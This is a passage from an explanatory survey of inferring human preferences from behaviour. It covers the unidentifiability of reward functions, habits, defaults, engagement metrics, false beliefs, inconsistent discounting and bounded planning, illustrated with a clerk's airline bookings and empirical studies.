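Other measures of simplicity seem to have the same problem. A penalty for slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. If only the reward function has to be simple, the indifferent pair does as well as possible, since its reward is zero. If only the planner has to be simple, the greedy pair does as well as possible. Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures that use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

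### How much a wrong guess can cost

Regret is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a system that knows the demonstrator's policy but not the planner. Whatever the system does, some reward function consistent with its observations makes its regret at least half the largest possible across all policies and reward functions.

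The factor of one half arises because no policy can do well under both a reward function and its negative. Suppose that, under R, the best policy is worth V_max, the worst is worth V_min, and the system's policy is worth V. If R is the true reward function, the system loses V_max − V. If −R is true, the worst policy under R is the best, and the system loses V − V_min. The two losses add up to V_max − V_min, so the larger is at least half of that. Choosing the R with the widest range between best and worst gives the theorem.

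In the clerk's case, suppose one airline is worth 2 points more per trip than the other, but the software doesn't know which. Always booking A loses either nothing or 2 points per trip. Choosing at random loses 1 point per trip on average, whichever airline is better, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

The theorem limits what a system can guarantee, but it doesn't predict the system's actual losses. If there is any good reason to think the clerk probably prefers A, the software can do better on average by booking A, but behaviour alone can't provide that reason.

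### What is proved and what is conjectured

The results about simplicity depend on a measure of complexity, which varies with the programming language. The regret bound and the theorem that any reward function can fit the behaviour don't depend on such a measure. In a language designed for the purpose, the program for the true planner and reward function could be a single 0, while every alternative would take pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as applying a planner, finding a maximum and reversing a sign take little code. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

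The degenerate pairs could also be far less probable than the simplest pair even if they are only slightly more complex. The standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of length, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

One objection is that the shortest description of human behaviour may be an account of what people want and how they reason. The degenerate pairs would then consist of that account plus some extra instructions, so the simplicity prior would favour the true explanation. But people may not have anything in their heads that resembles a reward function, and then the shortest description of their behaviour might not include goals.

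Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any "reasonable" pair of planner and reward function, one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs. They don't prove this, and they point out that formally defining "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem. They give three kinds of evidence. First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions. Third, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating goals from mistakes.

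Variation in judgement about what counts as a mistake is the most relevant of these. A complete description of behaviour already includes the effects of every bias, so the complexity of biases doesn't show that a reasonable explanation needs more information. But if two sensible people can know exactly what someone would do in every situation and still disagree about which actions are mistakes, behaviour can't settle their disagreement.

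Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of opposite goals remains. A reasonable explanation and its reversed version differ by little more than two minus signs. It would be strange to let such a small difference determine whether a system helps a person or works against them.

### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument without the formal theory. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes the practical limits on data and computation, but he still considers it wide open.

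His main point is that the software can improve on the clerk only through the error model, the part of the planner that describes how people fall short of their goals. A more accurate predictive model only brings the software closer to copying the clerk.

In the earlier calculation with ten bookings, the software treated the booking of B as a slip because of the Boltzmann rule. If the designers had instead assumed that the clerk booked A nine times out of habit and thought carefully only about the tenth booking, the software would have changed the other nine, given the same record.

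Standard machine learning gives no way to choose between these error models, because it selects models by how accurately they predict, and both predict the record equally well. Christiano also doubts that describing every way people depart from rationality would be any easier than describing human behaviour in full. Asking what the human brain is really optimising may not help either, because the most principled answer might be reproductive success, which people don't want an AI system to pursue on their behalf.

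### How people infer goals anyway

People work out one another's goals all the time, and often agree about them, even though Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. Designers could in principle give an AI system the same assumptions, if they could identify them.

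However, agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Everyone in the office could agree that the clerk prefers airline A for its service and still be wrong, because nobody knows about the air miles. People from different cultures also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

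A second reply is that reward learning already works in limited domains. Christiano agrees, and thinks a simple error model can be good enough where people act more or less rationally. He says the approach can work for tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably can't for tasks such as designing a city or running a company.

Goals are easier to separate from mistakes in narrow domains such as route planning. A designer who models drivers as caring about travel time, tolls and road quality rules out the possibility that they want to arrive late. This is a normative assumption, but hardly anyone would dispute it. By contrast, when a mayor rejects a new tram line, people may disagree about whether the decision was a mistake or reflected a different view of what the city needs, and an observer that has to choose between those explanations takes a side in that disagreement.

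Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, will let us infer the rest. In the clerk's case, assuming that people choose better options at least as often as worse ones would eliminate the reversed Boltzmann rule, and with it the conclusion that the clerk prefers B. Assuming that people also make fewer mistakes in easy decisions than in hard ones could narrow the possibilities further.

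Any added assumption, if wrong, can make the observer confident in the wrong goal. The assumption about better options is fairly safe, but it rules out only one of the three explanations in the clerk's table. It is consistent with both a clerk who prefers A and a clerk who books A from habit, so the observer needs some knowledge of how habits work to tell them apart.

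## Choices made from habit, by default or on impulse

Habit was one explanation for the clerk's bookings that the record could not rule out. Psychologists have tried for decades to tell habits from deliberate choices, and economists have measured how often people keep an option only because it is already in place. Their findings can improve an observer's model of the demonstrator, although the laboratory evidence on human habits is weaker than one might expect.

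### How psychologists test for a habit

A goal-directed choice depends on what a person expects to get from it and whether they currently want that. A habit is a learned link between a situation and a response, so the situation can trigger the response even when the person no longer wants the result. If airline A ends its air miles scheme, a clerk who books A for the miles will stop, but one who books it from habit may carry on.

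The outcome-devaluation test relies on this difference. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the original version for rats:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenters make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it a drug that makes it sick after eating them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing it.

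After moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want. After extensive training they keep pressing, and experimenters call this a habit.

The effect of training has been hard to reproduce in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but people with three days did not. De Wit and colleagues then made five attempts to produce habits through extra training, two of them with Tricomi's task, and all five failed. In one, students practised pressing foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists, some for 6 trials and others for 99. When the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, the students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected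 it.

Two later replications of the snack experiment also found no effect of training, but most participants in both groups kept pressing for the unwanted snack. The researchers concluded that a single day might be enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with money, so that one of the two outcomes meant a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly cut back on the losing response. The proportion was higher after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), which is the opposite of what habit theory predicts. Students who cut back less also tended to rate the losing outcome as more pleasant, so some may have misunderstood the instructions. But the correlation was only 0.32, so other causes are possible.

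The devaluation test therefore requires the experimenter to know that the person has stopped wanting the outcome. An observer of everyday behaviour usually doesn't know this, because it is still trying to find out what the person wants.

Putting people under time pressure gives clearer evidence of human habits. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, trained 28 people for six days and then changed which response was correct. With less than half a second to prepare, participants often gave the old response. An extra 0.3 seconds reduced these errors by about 19 percentage points. A devaluation test with 29 other people, after the same training, showed no such drop in errors. People seem to acquire fast automatic responses, but they can usually override them when they have time. The clerk has several minutes to compare flights, so these experiments give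 little reason to think the clerk couldn't choose differently.

### A model in which repetition is enough

Researchers disagree about what a habit stores. In one influential account, people estimate the average reward of each action from experience and favour actions that have been rewarding. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* calls this the habitual system, as distinct from the planning system. An observer could learn from such a habit what the person used to find rewarding.

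Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values* (2019), propose that habits ignore reward altogether. In their model, each action a has a habit strength H(a) in a given situation, which changes after every choice:

H(a) ← H(a) + α(c − H(a))

Here c is 1 if the person has just taken the action and 0 otherwise, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The strength of the chosen action moves towards 1, and the strengths of the others move towards 0. A separate goal-directed process learns what each action is worth, and the person's choice depends on a weighted combination of each action's strength and its learned worth.

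*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes a simulation in which an agent was rewarded half the time for action A and never for action B. After 1,000 trials the experimenters swapped the rewards. The agent's goal-directed process soon favoured B, but its habit continued to favour A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time. The model also reproduces the way heavily trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they don't want.

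Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the main prediction in people. Over five days, participants repeatedly chose between shapes worth fixed numbers of points. Two shapes could be worth the same, but one usually appeared beside a worse shape and the other beside a better one, so participants picked the first far more often. When the experimenters later offered the two together, participants tended to favour the one they had picked more often. Results from a second task, in which participants followed instructions and earned nothing, suggested that repetition can build a habit without reward.

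Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 people and found that a combination of working memory and a slower, habit-like process explained their learning from rewards better than standard reinforcement learning did. But the habits that Nebe and colleagues produced had little relation to those measured by older tests, and none to the habits participants reported in daily life. The experiments support the idea that repetition alone can influence choice, but they do not show how much of everyday behaviour it explains.

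### How repetition comes to look like preference

*By Force of Habit* (2020) divides an option's utility into an intrinsic part and a part that exists only because the person has picked the option before. The two parts together determine the choice, so an observer using the ordinary Boltzmann rule attributes both to preference.

Suppose the clerk considers the two airlines equally good. Let the learning rate be 0.1 and β be 1, and let habit add 3 × (H(A) − H(B)) to the log odds of booking A.

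1. For the first five trips, B doesn't fly the route. The clerk books A each time, and A's habit strength rises from 0 to 0.41, while B's stays at 0.
2. B starts flying the route. Because of the habit, the clerk now has a 77% chance of booking A. An observer that ignores habits infers that A is worth 1.2 points more than B.
3. The clerk happens to book A on the next eight trips. A's habit strength reaches 0.75 and its chance of being booked is 90%, as in the original record. The inferred gap is 2.2.
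4. After twelve more bookings of A, the strength is 0.93, the chance is 94% and the inferred gap is 2.8.

The clerk's real preference is zero throughout, but the observer infers a growing one. Habit can also reverse the apparent preference. If B were worth 1 point more to the clerk, the habit in step 3 would still lead the clerk to book A about 78% of the time, and the observer would conclude that A was better by 1.2 points. More bookings of this kind would make the observer more confident in that wrong conclusion.

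An obvious remedy is to include repetition in the behavioural model. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) models the choices of 60 people who practised a sequence of key presses over two days in this way. In the paper's simplest habit model, the odds of a choice depend on a weighted sum of the difference in learned value and the difference in how often the person has made each response. Models in which habits grew with repetition fitted the choices better than models based on reward alone.

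In the newest study of this kind, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 24 different sets of priorities, such as concern for the environment, and had them play three games in which their own gain conflicted with other aims. They estimated each model's preferences together with its tendency to repeat its last action, plan only one step ahead or choose at random. This joint estimate predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and estimates from one game helped somewhat in predicting choices in the others. The inferred preferences broadly but not fully matched the instructions. Accurate prediction doesn't prove that the method has divided behaviour correctly between preference and habit, for the reasons Christiano gave.

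To separate habit from taste, an observer needs cases in which the person's history favours one option but another is worth more to them. The clerk's first five trips are useful if the observer knows that B had no flights then, because the clerk's taste played no part in starting the habit.

### Defaults in pensions and health insurance

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. It can produce long records of apparently consistent behaviour even if the person never made a choice.

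Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan, a retirement savings scheme. Employees had previously needed to sign up. The company now put 3% of new employees' pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they opted out or changed the terms. Participation was 86% among these employees, against 49% among those hired in the year before the change. About three in five of the new participants kept both the default contribution and the default fund, a combination that only about one in a hundred of the earlier group had chosen.

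The study compared people hired at different times rather than assigning them at random, but attitudes to saving are unlikely to have changed so much in a year. The pattern was also not unique to one company. In *For Better or For Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues found participation above 85% at three large firms with automatic enrolment, with many employees staying at a low default savings rate.

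An observer that treated employees' default savings contributions as their preference would mainly learn what default the employer had set. This could cost the employees money. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) cites simulations by Madrian and Shea in which automatic enrolment may reduce total savings after a few years, compared with plans that require an active decision. Madrian and Shea attribute employees' tendency to keep the default partly to inertia and partly to treating it as investment advice. Employees who follow what they believe to be advice are making a considered choice, though perhaps one based on a false belief about why the company set the default at 3%.

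Separating inertia from preference is easier when some people have to choose without a default. Handel (2011), in *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that replaced its health plans. According to LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), the firm required every employee to make an active choice in the first year. In later years, employees stayed in their existing plan unless they chose another, even though premiums had changed considerably.

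Employees who joined in those later years had no existing plan to keep by default, and their choices reflected the new prices. Longer-serving employees mostly kept the plans they had chosen under the old prices. If the two groups are otherwise similar, inertia can explain this difference but preferences can't.

For some employees, the price changes made one plan worse than another no matter what medical care they needed. According to Econlib (2014), only 11% of these employees switched. Handel estimated that the average employee lost about $2,000 a year by staying with the default. This estimate combines several causes, including inattention and the difficulty of comparing plans, so it does not measure habit alone.

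Correcting such mistakes can also make people worse off on average. In Handel's model, if everyone chose better for themselves, sicker employees would concentrate in the more generous plan and drive up its premiums. Healthy employees who wanted generous cover would lose out, and average welfare would fall. An assistant that inferred each employee's preferences perfectly and switched their plans to match could therefore harm the group as a whole.

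### Impulse and engagement on online platforms

Online platforms learn from clicks, likes and viewing time, which they call engagement. The user is both the demonstrator and, if the platform is meant to serve users, the principal. But people often watch or read things on impulse and later regret it. One possible cause is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards.

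Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the user as having two decision processes. One is impulsive and responds to the next item, while the other weighs the item against better uses of the time. A simplified version shows why engagement is ambiguous. Suppose each post takes time worth W to the user and provides value v until the user has had enough. After each worthwhile post, the next is worthwhile too with probability q. Once the user has had enough, impulse leads to yet another post with probability p each time. The average value of a session is

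(v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first part is the gain from worthwhile posts, and the second is the time lost to the rest. Let W be 1 and v be 3.

| Feed | Worthwhile posts | Posts viewed on impulse | Total viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 1 | 6 | +9 |
| Harder to stop | 5 | 19 | 24 | −9 |
| Better content | 23 | 1 | 24 | +45 |

The last two feeds produce the same engagement, but one wastes the user's time and the other is the best of the three. A platform whose experiments measured only the number of posts viewed could not tell them apart, even if its owners cared only about the user's welfare.

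In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected about ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm had selected for each person, and about ten of the latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users rated both sets without knowing which was which.

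Among the political tweets, 62% of those selected by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological selection, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall, but they did not prefer its political tweets. Engagement therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to some of users' tastes, but a poor one when content provokes a strong reaction.

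The ratings are also an imperfect measure of preference, since people may say they want less angry content because that sounds more respectable. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have favoured views that users already held. Whether this feed is better depends partly on how much weight users' considered wishes should get.

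### When a habit does reflect a preference

Discarding habitual choices altogether would be a mistake, because a habit can preserve a sound decision. The clerk may have compared the airlines carefully in the first month, found A better for the manager and booked it ever since. Miller and colleagues' model allows for this because its habit process also learns from choices made by the goal-directed process.

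The philosophers Kalis and Ometto argue that many habitual actions are intentional and done for reasons. *Habit and identity* reports two psychological studies in which people rated 80 behaviours by how habitual they were and how well they expressed the "true self". The second study also tested whether the link between habit and the true self is strongest for habits tied to important goals or values. In Wagner and colleagues' experiment, participants relied on the practised response when it agreed with their goal and suppressed it when it didn't, which suggests that the habits people keep are often ones they find acceptable.

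Habits also save effort. If fares usually differ by only a few dollars, a clerk who spends ten minutes comparing them may be wasting the company's money. The habit is then sensible, but it reflects the time it takes to compare flights, not a preference for A. Software that can compare fares in a second need not copy it.

These explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change.

| Why the person keeps choosing A | Evidence that would support it |
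|---|---|
| An earlier considered choice that still holds | The person compared the options at the start, and picks A again when they have to choose afresh |
| An earlier considered choice that is out of date | The person compared the options at the start, but prices or needs have changed and a fresh choice favours B |
| Saving effort | The person switches when comparison becomes easy or the stakes rise |
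| Repetition alone | The choice began by accident, and the person keeps making it when switching is easy and worthwhile, but not once they stop to think |

The health-plan study fits the second row best. Employees had made an active choice in the first year, and many kept it after prices changed. The effort of switching may explain some of this, but avoiding an hour or two of paperwork is a poor reason to give up $2,000. Many of the automatically enrolled savers had made no considered choice, unless they took the default as advice.

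A choice is harder to interpret when nobody knows what the person noticed. An employee who does not switch to a better health plan may be acting from habit, or may have read the letter about premiums and misunderstood it.

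## Choices made with false beliefs, limited planning or inconsistent discounting

Suppose airline B is $40 cheaper than A but used to charge $60 for a suitcase, and the clerk doesn't know that it dropped the charge. The clerk books A, believing this saves the company $20. An observer with the current price list sees the clerk repeatedly pay $40 extra and concludes that the clerk strongly prefers A. *Data for IRL*, a forum post on the data that IRL needs, gives a similar example in which a person in a hurry takes the longer of two routes because they don't know about the shortcut. An observer that assumes they do know may infer that something along the longer route is rewarding.

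Both people plan well but have false beliefs about the world. To infer their preferences correctly, the observer has to work out which action would have been best if the person's beliefs were true. The observer must then infer both the beliefs and the reward function, and different combinations of the two can explain the same choices. On trips with a suitcase, the clerk's false belief would lead to the same bookings as a liking for A worth more than $40. The observer can distinguish these explanations by looking at trips without a suitcase, where only a clerk who likes A would still pay the higher fare.

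### Wrong beliefs about how actions work

People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. A driver who brakes on ice as if the road were dry may slide through a junction, and an observer that assumes the driver knew how the car would respond on ice would infer that the driver wanted to cross the junction.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer such beliefs. They use a version of the Boltzmann rule:

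P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the value of carrying on from the next state s′, and E is an average over the next states that the person expects. Standard IRL takes this average with the real transition function and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues use the person's internal model of the task instead, and estimate it in two stages:

1. The person attempts several tasks whose reward functions the observer already knows, such as steering to a marked target. The observer finds the internal model under which the person's actions would have been close to optimal.
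2. The observer keeps that internal model fixed and uses it to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

The known tasks supply information that, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, behaviour alone can't provide. A single task isn't enough, because an internal model in which every action leads straight to the target would explain anything the person did. Using several tasks with different targets rules out that model, because the same internal model has to explain the person's different behaviour in each task.

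Reddy and colleagues first simulated a person on a 7 × 7 grid who had the controls mixed up, so that "left" might move them down. IRL failed to learn the rewards under the assumption that the person knew the controls, but learned them accurately with the internal model from stage one. A method that estimated the rewards and the internal model at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

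They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players often crashed or flew out of bounds, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The internal model that best explained their play was a slower version of the game. To assist them, software used this model to work out where the player expected each key press to take the craft, then chose the thrust that would take it there in the real game. With this assistance, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

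The internal model was useful, but nobody knows what the players believed. A player who understood the physics but reacted too slowly would also seem to expect a slower game. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may plan with a simplified model even when they know the real one. The assisted craft also moved 30% more slowly on average, which may have made landing easier regardless of what the players believed. The players' goal was known, so only the simulation tested whether the method can recover unknown rewards.

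### Preferences that reverse as time passes

The standard model of a demonstrator discounts exponentially, giving a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives the same reward the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience.

With k = 1 and delay measured in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting never causes such a reversal, because one extra day of waiting always multiplies the value by the same γ. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that it is the only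 form of discounting that never causes one.

They give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym, where joining is worth −1, exercising −16, and the benefits, one step later, 30. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person doesn't exercise. An observer that assumes consistent discounting has to explain the purchase as an error or as a liking for gym memberships.

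The person joins the gym if they are naive, which is economists' term for someone who expects their future self to stick to the plan. A sophisticated person correctly predicts the change of mind and doesn't join.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built both types into an observer's model of the demonstrator. Their choice rule is

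P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

U is the undiscounted utility, which serves as the reward function. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. The delay d is 0 whenever the person actually acts. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. A naive person assumes their future self will choose with delay d + 1, weighing the options as they do now, while a sophisticated person knows their future self will choose with delay 0.

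In the main example, people walk through a grid of streets to find lunch. A donut shop has two identical branches, D1 and D2, and the shortest way to a vegetarian cafe passes D2. Each meal has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting but regretted later. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −4 afterwards, a cafe meal is worth 4 on arrival and 12 afterwards, and k is 1.

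| Option | Value at the start | Value at the door of D2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1, 4 steps away | 1.33 | – |
| D2, 5 steps away | 1.10 | 8.00 |
| Cafe by the short route, 7 steps away | 1.83 | 4.33 |
| Cafe by a longer route, 9 steps away | 1.49 | – |

Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe by the short route and ends up in D2. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, so she foresees that the short route would end at D2 and reaches the cafe by the longer one. If there were no longer route, she would go straight to D1.

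An observer using the ordinary Boltzmann rule can explain each walk only by assuming an error. If Alice wanted a donut, she should have gone to D1, which was nearer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have walked past D2. Beth's detour looks like a waste of time.

### Inferring tastes, beliefs and discounting together

The observer doesn't know in advance which type of person it is watching. Evans and colleagues therefore make each hypothesis a complete description of the demonstrator: the utilities U, the beliefs p, the type Y (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the impatience k and the rationality parameter β. Bayes' rule then applies to all five at once:

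P(U, p, Y, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, p, Y, k, β) × P(U, p, Y, k, β)

Before seeing any actions, the observer treats all values within fixed limits as equally likely. The computation simply goes through a grid of combinations.

If Alice knows the area, there are two main explanations for her walk. Either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than a donut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist D2.

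A false belief can also explain Beth's choice. Suppose a noodle shop on her route is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. This explanation only works if she believed the shop was open and strongly liked noodles. If she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of how much she likes noodles.

In a third example, the same person makes three trips, ending up at the donut shop twice and taking Beth's detour to the cafe once. A model without inconsistent discounting infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. Temptation can explain the two donut trips, but someone who prefers donuts would have little reason to take the detour.

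A probability of 0.59 only weakly supports the conclusion that Alice prefers the cafe, and it would be higher if the designers' prior gave less weight to very noisy behaviour. The conclusion also depends on what "prefers" means. Evans and colleagues compare utilities before discounting, which favours the plan Alice makes at a distance over the desire she has at the door. Her choices don't show which of the two should count. Skalse and Abate point out that once preferences change over time, it is no longer clear what makes one policy better than another.

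Evans and colleagues compared their model's conclusions with those of human judges in three experiments.

- In the first, 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe, followed by Alice's walk or Beth's. They rated four explanations, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.
- In the second, 71 people saw one of the walks without any background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking D2's donuts better, were more common than temptation. The model also favoured them, because temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.
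- In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so this could be an even split, but many of the judges clearly did more than count visits.

These results suggest that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do. They don't show that either interpretation is right, because there were no real person's preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work.

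### How much choices reveal about discounting

Economists often use a simpler model of present bias, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A reward now counts in full, while a reward t periods away gets the weight bδᵗ, where b is below 1 for a person with present bias. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that for any b and δ, some utility function reproduces the person's choice probabilities exactly. For example, a person who never exercises may have a strong present bias or may dislike exercise.

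Separating b from δ requires something that changes the future consequences of a choice without changing its immediate appeal. Such a change usually leaves only a limited number of possible values for b and δ, but Abbring and colleagues find that they remain hard to estimate in practice. The data determine the product bδ well but not each factor, because b and δ are almost interchangeable in the equations.

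Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for more direct evidence, such as preference reversals or a willingness to limit one's own future choices. Someone who locks savings away for no immediate gain probably expects to be tempted to spend them. Beth's detour is such evidence, because she walks further to keep away from D2.

Skalse and Abate's finding that Boltzmann choices reveal a person's full ranking of policies assumed exponential discounting. They prove that under other forms of discounting, no IRL algorithm can, in general, learn enough about the reward function to identify the right policy, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person's behaviour, including how they discount.

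### Planners that stop early

The Boltzmann rule ignores how hard the best option is to find, so it is a poor model of someone who misses that option, such as a clerk who never opens page two. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a maze that contains an orange star and a blue one. When both are easy to find, the agent goes to the orange star. When the path to the orange star is the same length but harder to work out, the agent goes to the blue one. The Boltzmann rule predicts the same choice in both mazes, since the values of the two paths haven't changed. An observer relying on it would have to conclude that the agent's taste had changed or that one choice was a mistake.

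Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, replace random errors in action with limits on planning. Their simulated person plans as follows:

1. Draw a search budget at random. Medium budgets are the most likely, and very long searches are rare.
2. Search for a route to the goal, usually exploring the most promising states first, until the budget runs out.
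3. Carry out the partial plan found so far.
4. Plan again when the partial plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The observer keeps several guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan to reach it. After each new action, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it. The observer extends a plan only when it runs out.

In one test, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door. The agent picks up one key, sets off, and turns back for a second key, which only the blue gem requires. At this point the new method switches to inferring that the blue gem is the goal. Bayesian IRL still gives the yellow gem a high probability, because turning back is a fairly likely accident under the Boltzmann rule. In another maze, the agent uses its only key too early and can never reach the blue gem. The new method identifies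 the blue gem as the goal from the failed attempt, whereas methods that assume people pursue only what they can still achieve would rule it out.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at intervals in ten such mazes. The new method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. The two methods were closer in how often they identified the true goal. Halfway through an episode in the gem mazes, the new method ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, against 60% for a version of Bayesian IRL that had seen the agents' paths in advance. Three quarters of the way through, the new method was still at 74%, while Bayesian IRL had reached 80%. The new method's main advantage was therefore that it reached the answer sooner and with less computation. When five real people moved through the gem mazes, it ranked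 the true goal first 79% of the time at the three-quarter point. However, it had only three gems to choose from, and human goals are rarely confined to a short list.

Jacob and colleagues estimate how much planning each person does. They assume people plan with a procedure that can stop at any point and still give an answer, such as looking ahead one more step at a time. Every longer search includes the shorter ones, so testing all planning budgets up to 20 steps takes no more time than testing a budget of 20 alone. The observer can then fit the reward function together with each person's range of budgets.

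Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze. It predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and inferred almost perfectly how far ahead they looked. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the estimated rewards, which suggests that an observer can measure how far someone plans and still be wrong about what they want.

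The advantage was much smaller with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour and the other picks it out, the method was about as accurate as the Boltzmann model. In chess it predicted 44.17% of moves, against 43.77% for the best existing approach. The budgets seem meaningful, since they rose with the players' ratings and with the time allowed per move. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that chess players want to win. The budget is much harder to interpret when the goal is also unknown, because a clerk who stops at page one may be a poor planner or may not care enough to continue.

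### Demonstrators who are still learning

The models above assume that the demonstrator's way of choosing stays the same, but a new clerk's way of choosing changes with experience.

Giles and Chan (2020) show in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that such changes can be informative. Suppose pressing either of two buttons produces an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. A person who is still learning might press one button and get an apple. They then become more likely to press the same button again if they prefer apples, or to switch if they prefer bananas, so an observer can learn about their preferences from how they react to each outcome.

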